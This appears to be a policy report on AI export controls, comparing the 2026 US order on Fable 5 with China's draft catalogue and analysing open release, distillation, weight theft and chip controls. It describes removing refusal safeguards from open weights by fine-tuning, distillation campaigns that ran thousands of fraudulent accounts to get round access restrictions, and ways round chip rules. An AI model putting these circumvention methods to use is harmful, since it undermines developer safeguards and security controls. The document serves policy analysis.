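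Commerce could reply that a customer can extract much of a model's ability through distillation. The Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to something like the source code, yet the deemed export rules expressly exclude object code. By the same reasoning, the possibility that a customer will distil a model should not make access to it a release.

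The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is good but incomplete. Reverse engineering recovers the design of one program, usually slowly, whereas distillation can transfer a broad set of abilities to a competitor in months. This difference is a reason to change the law, but it does not prove that existing rules cover access to models.

Commerce's theory could also put Fable 5 outside American export rules, which exempt software already available to the public without restrictions. If using a hosted model amounts to receiving it, Anthropic may have been releasing Fable 5 to the public ever since it opened the model to customers.

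Another problem is that the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Denmark, while one of its two legal bases concerns military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other basis is broader. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, but only on their export, re-export or transfer.

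Sanctions law is a possible alternative, and the US Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services to Russia. But the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", and an AI's answers may qualify. The Harvard Law Review concludes that no single set of powers clearly supports what Commerce did.

The courts may not soon decide whether such orders are lawful. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. A court has less reason to rule on an order that no longer applies. Anthropic had complied before anyone could test the order in court, so it took effect without a clear legal basis. A developer that receives a similar order will also have to choose between obeying at once and risking penalties while it contests the order.

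Congress could give the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed a bill that would do this, the Remote Access Security Act, in January 2026, but it was still pending in Congress on 30 June. Its supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent American chips over the internet. The law firm Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department does not yet have this power.

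The act would not be enough by itself, because it covers access to items that export law already controls. Commerce would still need a lawful control on the models, and the department no longer enforces the one entry written for model weights. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it and publish an interim entry based on them. Developers would then know before a launch whether they needed a licence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for something similar days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside testers found too dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

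### China's draft

China faces the problem too, because many of its leading developers publish their models' weights. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) describes a July speech in Shanghai in which Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open source but also called for laws and early-warning systems to keep AI secure. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on publishing them. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) compared the possible limits with the American order, which the US Commerce Department had by then withdrawn.

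On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of China's export-control catalogue that was much milder than the strictest of those options. It would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of these at all and would need a licence for the other 26. The ministry said that the revision was routine and not aimed at any particular country. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the draft came while China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety.

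Some of the bans directly concern security. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and for AI agents that serve national defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and alter malicious code. Exporting AI that helps people find software flaws would require a licence, perhaps because defenders use it too.

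DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes a draft that would cover top-ranked general models. A test based on rank would keep up with progress better than the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it would depend on the choice of benchmark. The same Chinese model has beaten its American rivals on one hacking test and trailed them on another.

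The ministry's spokesperson said that whether the draft's controls apply depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China, according to *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A company would therefore need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, though the licence would be automatic if the computers belonged to the company's own overseas cloud. The company would not need a licence to let foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

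Open-source releases would also get automatic licences, approved more or less on filing, and technology already in the public domain would stay outside the controls. For now, the draft would not stop a company like Moonshot from publishing a restricted model. But the company would have to notify the ministry first, and officials could later replace the automatic approval with a real review. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply of open models, even though it is not doing so now.

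One part of the controls has been in force since 16 October and requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies, including any already under way on that date. Exporters decide for themselves whether the requirement applies to them. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the rest was open for comment until 15 November. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still called the controls "proposed" on 2 November, and no final version appears to have come out by early December.

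### What each approach can stop

The American order and the Chinese draft differ most on hosted access.

| What a foreign user wants to do | US order of June 2026 | Chinese draft, for restricted models |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model through an app or programming interface | Needs a licence | No licence |
| Use the model while working for its developer, in the developer's country | Needs a licence | Probably no licence, since nothing leaves China |
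| Use a copy on the developer's own servers abroad | Needs a licence | Automatic licence |
| Run a copy on the user's own computers abroad | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Download weights that the developer has already published | Not covered | Not covered |

A control on access can stop someone who needs only a model's answers. This matters most for hacking, because a hacker can do a great deal of damage with an ordinary account. Access controls also make distillation harder, because a rival that cannot query the model has no answers to train on. The control takes effect immediately, and the government can lift it as quickly as Commerce did. However, the developer has to know who its users are. Someone can get around a rule based on nationality by paying an American to open an account or by stealing a password, and a developer that cannot verify who its users are has to shut everyone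 out.

Under the Chinese draft, a foreign hacker could still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet, and a foreign company could still distil it, unless the developer noticed and closed the account. The draft can, however, prevent the delivery of a private copy to a foreign customer. Chinese developers would keep control of their hosted models and continue to earn money abroad.

A foreign army may need a private copy of a model's weights, which it can run on its own protected computers, more than it needs access through an account. Few generals would send the locations of their forces to a server in Beijing, or rely in a war on a service that another government could switch off. The Chinese draft would therefore make it harder for armies to get the weights they want, while the American order also stopped people who only needed an account. The draft would have little effect on armies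 as long as Chinese companies keep publishing models that are nearly as good as the restricted ones, since armies can download those instead.

The draft also has a gap for narrow military software. It exempts lightweight versions of a restricted model that run on a user's own device, even though their weights leave China. It also exempts products made with the listed technologies, so a drone with recognition software would need a licence only if another Chinese rule covered it. China controls some drones and drone parts under separate rules. Officials who want to stop a targeting model may do better to look for the weapon that carries it, because customs officers can inspect a physical object.

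## How models reach others without a licence

An army can often get its own copy of a capable model without asking any government. It can download a model whose developer has published the weights, train an imitation on another model's answers, or steal a model's weights.

### Open release

A developer cannot recall published weights, because a downloaded model runs without contacting the developer. A model refuses dangerous requests mainly because its developer trained it to, usually late in the process. This behaviour is stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights can remove these safeguards through further training, called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training and can leave the model's knowledge largely intact. An army may not need to remove the safeguards, since few models refuse to translate a document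 or summarise a report.

In June 2024, a group that included researchers from the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), described a chatbot called ChatBIT. They had built it on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which the American company Meta had released, and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms banned military use, but Meta had no way to enforce them on a copy in Beijing. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 26 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single data-centre chip.

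The PLA has since turned to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of PLA procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months. That is a small number for a website that posts about 25,000 notices a day. A separate Reuters review, carried by TechCentral, found a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied three years of procurement documents and also found the PLA adopting commercial language models, according to CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

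These documents are better evidence of what the PLA wants to buy than of what its units can do.

| Use | Documented | Claimed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT, built on Llama | PLA-linked researchers built it and published a description | How well it works, and whether any unit uses it |
| PLA tools built on DeepSeek | Tenders and contract awards | How many tools the contractors have delivered |
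| Norinco's P60 military vehicle | The company unveiled it in February 2025 and said it used DeepSeek | What the model does in the vehicle |
| Drone swarms that target small aircraft | Beihang University filed a patent that uses DeepSeek | Whether a working swarm exists |
| Battle planning | Xi'an Technological University published a summary of its results | That the system assessed 10,000 scenarios in 48 seconds, against 48 hours for human planners |

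Some Chinese military experts doubt that DeepSeek is suitable for military use. The Jamestown Foundation describes one paper that recommends it for drones because of its small size, and another, from an artillery academy, that calls R1 far too large for them. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each, while the largest Jetson Orin module has 64 gigabytes of memory. The second paper is therefore right about R1, but DeepSeek also publishes much smaller models that would fit. Other evaluators complain that tests use too few samples and that target assignments are too aggressive.

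The PLA could probably have obtained DeepSeek's models even if the company had kept the weights private, because Chinese companies have little room to refuse their own army. Its use of DeepSeek is therefore stronger evidence that these models have military value than that publishing them helps them spread. ChatBIT is better evidence that publishing has this effect, since Meta would not have given the PLA a copy of its model. Any other army can now adapt published models as ChatBIT's makers did, and can start from far more capable ones.

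### Distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. A strong model can supply millions of worked solutions to the problems the developer cares about, whereas ordinary text from the internet is full of mistakes and irrelevant material. The strong model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, so that training makes the better attempts more likely. The developer does not need the strong model's weights for either method.

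Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models, and it is not illegal in itself. The dispute is about rivals who distil a developer's models secretly and against its terms. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get round this restriction. In June the company told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run a larger campaign, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

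| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Hundreds, part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June 2026) | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

The Alibaba campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account made only about 26, no more than a busy programmer might make. Anthropic therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods or thousands of near-identical requests. Many of the accounts belong to companies that resell access. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the laboratories' requests with those of ordinary customers, and when Anthropic closed one account, the network opened another. MiniMax also adapted quickly, redirecting nearly half its traffic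 to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

OpenAI has made similar accusations. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. In testimony to the same committee, Mahmood quoted OpenAI's description of the methods as "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

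The numbers come from the companies' own logs, which outsiders can't check, and both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse. China's commerce ministry rejects the charge. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it said that there was no evidence and that many American companies distil Chinese models. However, Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found developers using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

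It is harder to establish how much distillation contributed to any particular model. On 22 July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. But Fable was offline for almost three of the five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. The ministry also cites the short interval between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt the charge. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a prepared laboratory can use even a few days, though probably to improve a largely finished model rather than build a new one.

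Anthropic says that distilled copies are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, since a rival has no reason to collect examples of refusals. A copy is strongest in the areas where its developer asked the original the most questions, and it learns little from requests that the original refused. The developer still needs a capable model of its own and the chips to train it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks that distillation can bring China within a few months of the best American models but not level with them.

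If each of Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens, the answers alone would cost about $1.4 million, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model from scratch.

Developers have started to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, partly because such safeguards had become more effective. This suggests that developers can slow their imitators, although the claim that safeguards contributed to the delay rests on one anonymous source, and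 Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the same month.

### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, with all its abilities. The best-known guide to preventing this comes from RAND (2024), an American research organisation. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and sending in armed men. They defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before.

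| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second login step and records of who opened the files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
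| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

The limit on outgoing data works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. If the hardware let out only 10 million bits a second, copying the 1.4-terabyte model described earlier would take 13 days instead of about three hours, even if the thief used the entire line. The same line could carry about 300,000 tokens of answers a second, enough for thousands of users. Some of RAND's experts considered the limit extremely useful, while others thought it would be ineffective and get in the way of legitimate work.

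They agreed even less about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has since set out detailed draft requirements, though this does not show that any laboratory meets them.

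*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that AI laboratories' security levels are not public and offers only an estimate of them. Anthropic came closest to disclosing its level in May 2025, when it announced protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated attackers. That is roughly SL3, so a determined great power can probably still steal a frontier model.

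Attackers have also improved since RAND wrote its definitions. A criminal group with a good open-weight hacking model may now be able to find flaws that only a state could have found in 2024, so defences designed to stop such a group then may not stop it now. But the laboratories have the strongest models and can use them to search their own systems for flaws first.

Training methods can leak as well as model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an engineer can give away a valuable method in a brief conversation. A rival that learns the method still has to pay for the training, so this kind of leak mainly helps states that already have many chips.

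### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and Moonshot had promised to publish its weights. Reports soon followed that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Microsoft published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations eventually signed it, including Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

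The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers keep control of their data. They admitted that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they said defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They also wanted governments to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

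Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He most fears an authoritarian state having better models than the United States, whether or not it publishes them. The most dangerous model, he wrote, might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the PLA and China's security services. He wants tighter control of chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

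The two sides therefore agreed on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei mainly objected to the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions before release.

The signatories' comparison with open-source software is weakest on this point. When programmers find a flaw in open software, its users install the repair because the flaw endangers them. If researchers find that an open model helps people make weapons, the developer can publish a safer version, but anyone who wants to make a weapon will keep the old version. Openness is much more useful for fixing flaws that harm a model's users than for removing abilities that users want to misuse.

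Both sides also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, Microsoft rents out computers to run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. The White House took a position between them, defending open-weight models while condemning large-scale covert distillation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### The military case for openness, and against it

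The letter is mostly about business, but its signatories include Palantir, which builds Maven, and its arguments about control also apply to armed forces. An ally that has a model's weights can run it on its own secret network and adapt it to its own language and equipment, without sending its troops' positions to an American company. It also keeps the model if that company goes out of business or has a dispute with the US government. In June 2026, allied users of Fable 5 lost access within hours because of a dispute between the US government and Anthropic.

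A military that holds the weights can also test a model for as long as it likes, under its own conditions, and check that nobody has changed it since the last test. A hosted model, by contrast, may change whenever the developer updates it.

If an army uses a published vision model to find tanks, its opponent can download the same model and test camouflage patterns until the model misses the tanks. Some Chinese analysts cited by the Jamestown Foundation worry about this kind of manipulation. Fine-tuning on secret data makes the army's version harder to predict, but it will probably still share many weaknesses with the published one.

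The other drawback of open weights is that a government cannot give them to its allies alone. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) recommends nearly the opposite approach, in which the Pentagon would station staff inside the leading AI companies and get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a time before their public release. That would preserve a lead, but it would also leave allies waiting and make the Pentagon more dependent on a few suppliers. Openness makes more sense for models that trail the frontier, because rivals already have something similar and allies gain a tool they can rely on.

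### The route that matters to a poorer state

Open release matters most for a state with modest means, which can download the weights without employing spies or opening fraudulent accounts. The ten or so H200 chips that can hold even a very large model cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and many military tasks need only a much smaller model. The state's capability will be behind the frontier, by about four to seven months in hacking, but training its staff may take longer than that.

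Such a state has little to gain from theft. It would have to beat security designed to stop criminal syndicates, for a model only a few months ahead of those it could download anyway. Distilling a closed frontier model also makes little sense for a state that lacks the chips to train a large model. It could, however, distil an open-weight model into a small one for a particular task, using its own computers, where no developer could see the requests.

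Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no control can limit their spread. Governments can act before publication, for example by requiring safety tests, but a rule in one country does not bind developers in another. China's draft controls would approve open releases automatically. Better security can reduce theft, and it can probably keep out a small state long before it can stop a great power. Developers can limit distillation because they see every request, but they have to block enough of it to make a difference without driving away honest customers.

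Controls on distillation could still affect states that never distil a frontier model. If Chinese laboratories distil Claude and publish the resulting models' weights, an army that downloads those weights also benefits. Slowing distillation would make that army wait longer for the next model, but probably by months rather than years, because the laboratories also do their own research and could keep publishing the results.

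## Whether controls on chips hold back military AI

An army that has downloaded a model's weights still needs chips to run them. It may also want chips to train its own frontier model, or to run a small model on a drone. These uses need such different amounts of hardware that a control can block one and hardly affect another.

### How many chips each use needs

Training a frontier model takes the most chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number for GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites experts who think training could require millions by 2030. The chips all work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so developers put them in one building or in sites joined by very fast links.

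Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3 is the same size as the 1.4-terabyte model described earlier, whose weights fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and H200s usually come in servers of eight, so an owner would probably use two servers. Together they have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, about 850 of which remain after loading the weights. If an AI agent on a long task uses 10 gigabytes, two servers can run about 85 agents at once.

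That might be enough for a headquarters that wants its reports summarised, or for a hacking unit with a few targets. Running 10,000 agents would take about 118 pairs of servers, or nearly 1,900 chips. At roughly 10 kilowatts each, the servers would draw 2.4 megawatts before cooling, so they would need a small data centre. The 10 gigabytes per agent is an assumption. Many agents sharing the same chips would slow each other down.

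Two servers are hopeless for training. Suppose that a training run takes 10²⁶ operations, and that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 500 years

With 25,000 chips, the same run would take about four months. A control that leaves a state with a few dozen good chips therefore stops it from training a frontier model but not from using one. *Sovereign by necessity?* likewise concludes that small and middle powers can run models on their own hardware but cannot train them as fast as the leaders do.

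The vision model in a drone needs least of all, since a single small module can run it.

### Where the controls bind

The size of China's data centres is good evidence that the controls work on large-scale computing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest data centres. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could supply. Coloured smears around some of the fans showed that they were turning, which suggested those buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

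They estimated that Horinger has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate was 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents, which would put Horinger nearer 5.5 per cent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach only 141,000 in early 2028.

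China could make up for smaller sites by building more of them, but it is also short of chips. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and each does about three-quarters as much work as an H100. All of them together would have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

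One cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce a ninth as much computing power.

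Nvidia had a long lead before the controls began, so the controls do not explain the whole gap. But Chinese companies would buy American chips if they could. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Developers can train on Chinese chips at extra cost. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as buggy and poorly documented.

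Chinese developers also expect losing chips abroad to slow their releases. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, already late, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and a company that wants looser rules has a reason to stress the harm. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on a 750-billion-parameter model, perform like a model with two to three trillion parameters.

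Slower releases would also affect armies that download Chinese models. Suppose each new open model is four months behind the closed frontier when it is released. With a release every six months, the newest open model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every 12 months, it is between four and 16 months behind, or ten on average. An army using these models would therefore be three months further behind on average, or less if another developer released a good model in between.

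The shortage does much less to stop the PLA from running models that already exist. One per cent of Horinger's capacity could run dozens of copies of Kimi K3, and a government can give its military priority for scarce chips, so civilian companies would run short long before the military did. The controls hold the PLA back mainly by delaying the models it will use next.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China illegally. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If each was as powerful as an H100, 140,000 chips would have more computing power than Horinger, though divided among many buyers.

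Prosecutions reveal individual smuggling schemes, but not the total number of chips smuggled. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each. Smuggling on this scale helps buyers who want to run models far more than those who want to train them. The chips would make up only a fifth of the cluster that trained GPT-4, but they could fill more than 300 pairs of servers. If they were all H200s, each pair would have enough memory to hold a copy of Kimi K3.

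Moonshot is accused of both owning and renting chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of distillation and said it had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models (*Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with another Blackwell chip. Moonshot disputes the documents. If each server had the usual eight chips, the deal covered 256 chips, which is enough to run models or small experiments but far too few to train a frontier model.

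### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company could often rent chips abroad that it could not import. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated rented computing power, much like remote use of software, as outside its export rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the rules therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers in places where the chips themselves needed a licence. Kratsios said that Moonshot's use of GB300s in Thailand broke American export rules, but given BIS's long-standing position, that is open to dispute if the company only rented the chips.

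The amount of rented computing is even harder to estimate than the number of smuggled chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* noted in May 2026 that there was no cap on how much a customer could rent, even of Blackwell chips, and that cloud providers did not publish how much customers rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that providers should have to check who their customers are, because the US government cannot otherwise know how China uses American computing power. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that in early November Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe.

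On 19 November BIS brought in a rule aimed at this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

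"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). To find a chip's TPP, engineers multiply the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit of 760 chips is about 3 per cent of the number that trained GPT-4, so the rule should make it hard to rent enough for a frontier training run. But 760 chips fill 47 pairs of servers, enough to run about 4,000 agents on the earlier assumptions. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so a customer could rent more by using separate data centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it works well for running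 separate copies of a finished model, which need not communicate.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt but must accept reporting requirements. A front company can still get around the rule if it hides its real owner well enough that the supplier has no reason to suspect anything. Although the rule tightens controls on chips, it formally deletes the export-control entry for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, which was the department's only specific control on those files.

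It is too early to measure the effect, because data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. There are early signs. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 fell 7 per cent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Other changes in supply and demand could also have lowered the price.

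### The defence bill

Congress is close to putting chip limits into law. By early December, lawmakers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The most important, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act, as first introduced in 2025, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines, some of which come from allies such as the Netherlands.

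The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the bill's latest text, dated 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) confirms that it contains all three measures and cites Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The measures were not yet law. Beijing had objected in July that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

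The executive branch can now relax its chip rules on its own, as it did for the H200. A ban in law would prevent it from doing so for Blackwell chips. But the United States still allows H200 exports to China case by case, and two H200 servers are enough to run Kimi K3. The ban would therefore limit training and very large-scale use more than it would keep an army from using existing models.

Other states cannot easily turn to China for chips instead. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home. For now, the shortage gives American licensing officials more influence over countries that want large data centres.

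### The chip inside the drone

The Jetson Orin modules that Ukrainian specialists found in Russian drones are small computers that Nvidia makes for robots, cameras and factory machines. Each has a processor, a graphics chip and memory on one board, and uses between about 7 and 60 watts, compared with up to 700 for an H200. Engineers, universities and hobbyists can buy Jetsons from distributors and online shops. In December 2024 Nvidia cut the price of its cheapest Orin developer kit to $249.

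The Jetson module's performance is far below the limits for data-centre chips. Gupta and Reddie rate it at about one-fourteenth of an H200, which gives it a TPP of roughly 1,130. American controls on AI chips generally start at 4,800, and the lower limits for some compact designs are still above 1,130. The limit in the November rule equals the combined performance of more than 10,000 Jetsons, while a drone needs only one. Officials could lower the limits, but they would then have to license many gaming computers too.

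Sanctions on Russia do cover the Jetson, because they ban most electronics regardless of computing power. The presence of Jetson modules in Russian drones reflects a failure of enforcement more than a gap in the law. Enforcement is hard because the product has many legitimate buyers. A company in a third country can plausibly claim to need a few hundred for a robotics business, then resell them. Ten thousand would cost about $2.5 million at the price of the cheapest kit, which is less than the price of two Tomahawk missiles.

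Tighter enforcement might make terminal guidance more expensive without stopping armies from using it. If sanctions tripled the $100 price of guidance for the $500 drone in the earlier example, each hit would cost about $1,140 instead of $860, still less than half the cost without guidance. A maker that could not get Jetsons might use a weaker Chinese board and a smaller model. The switch would take its engineers time and could reduce accuracy, so sanctions may still be worth enforcing, but they cannot keep this kind of software out of weapons.

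### Whether compute is the wrong thing to measure

Gupta and Reddie think American policy has a deeper problem than a few badly chosen limits, because it wrongly assumes that the danger from AI rises with the compute used to train language models. Governments adopted compute as a stand-in for danger because officials can count chips, and then began to treat limiting compute as the goal. Compute can be a poor measure of danger, as it is for drone software.

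They also argue that the policy is unstable because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent. When companies complained about the cost of the January 2025 rule, officials had no agreed way to judge what the country would lose by dropping it. Later that year the debate shifted from weapons to business terms, and the administration approved H200 sales to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

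Gupta and Reddie would judge a system by its intended use or by what it can already do. A small model that reliably finds radars on warships would count as a weapon, while a large model with no credible harmful use would not. Regularly updated tests would cover data and algorithms as well as compute, and officials could use the results to adjust export limits.

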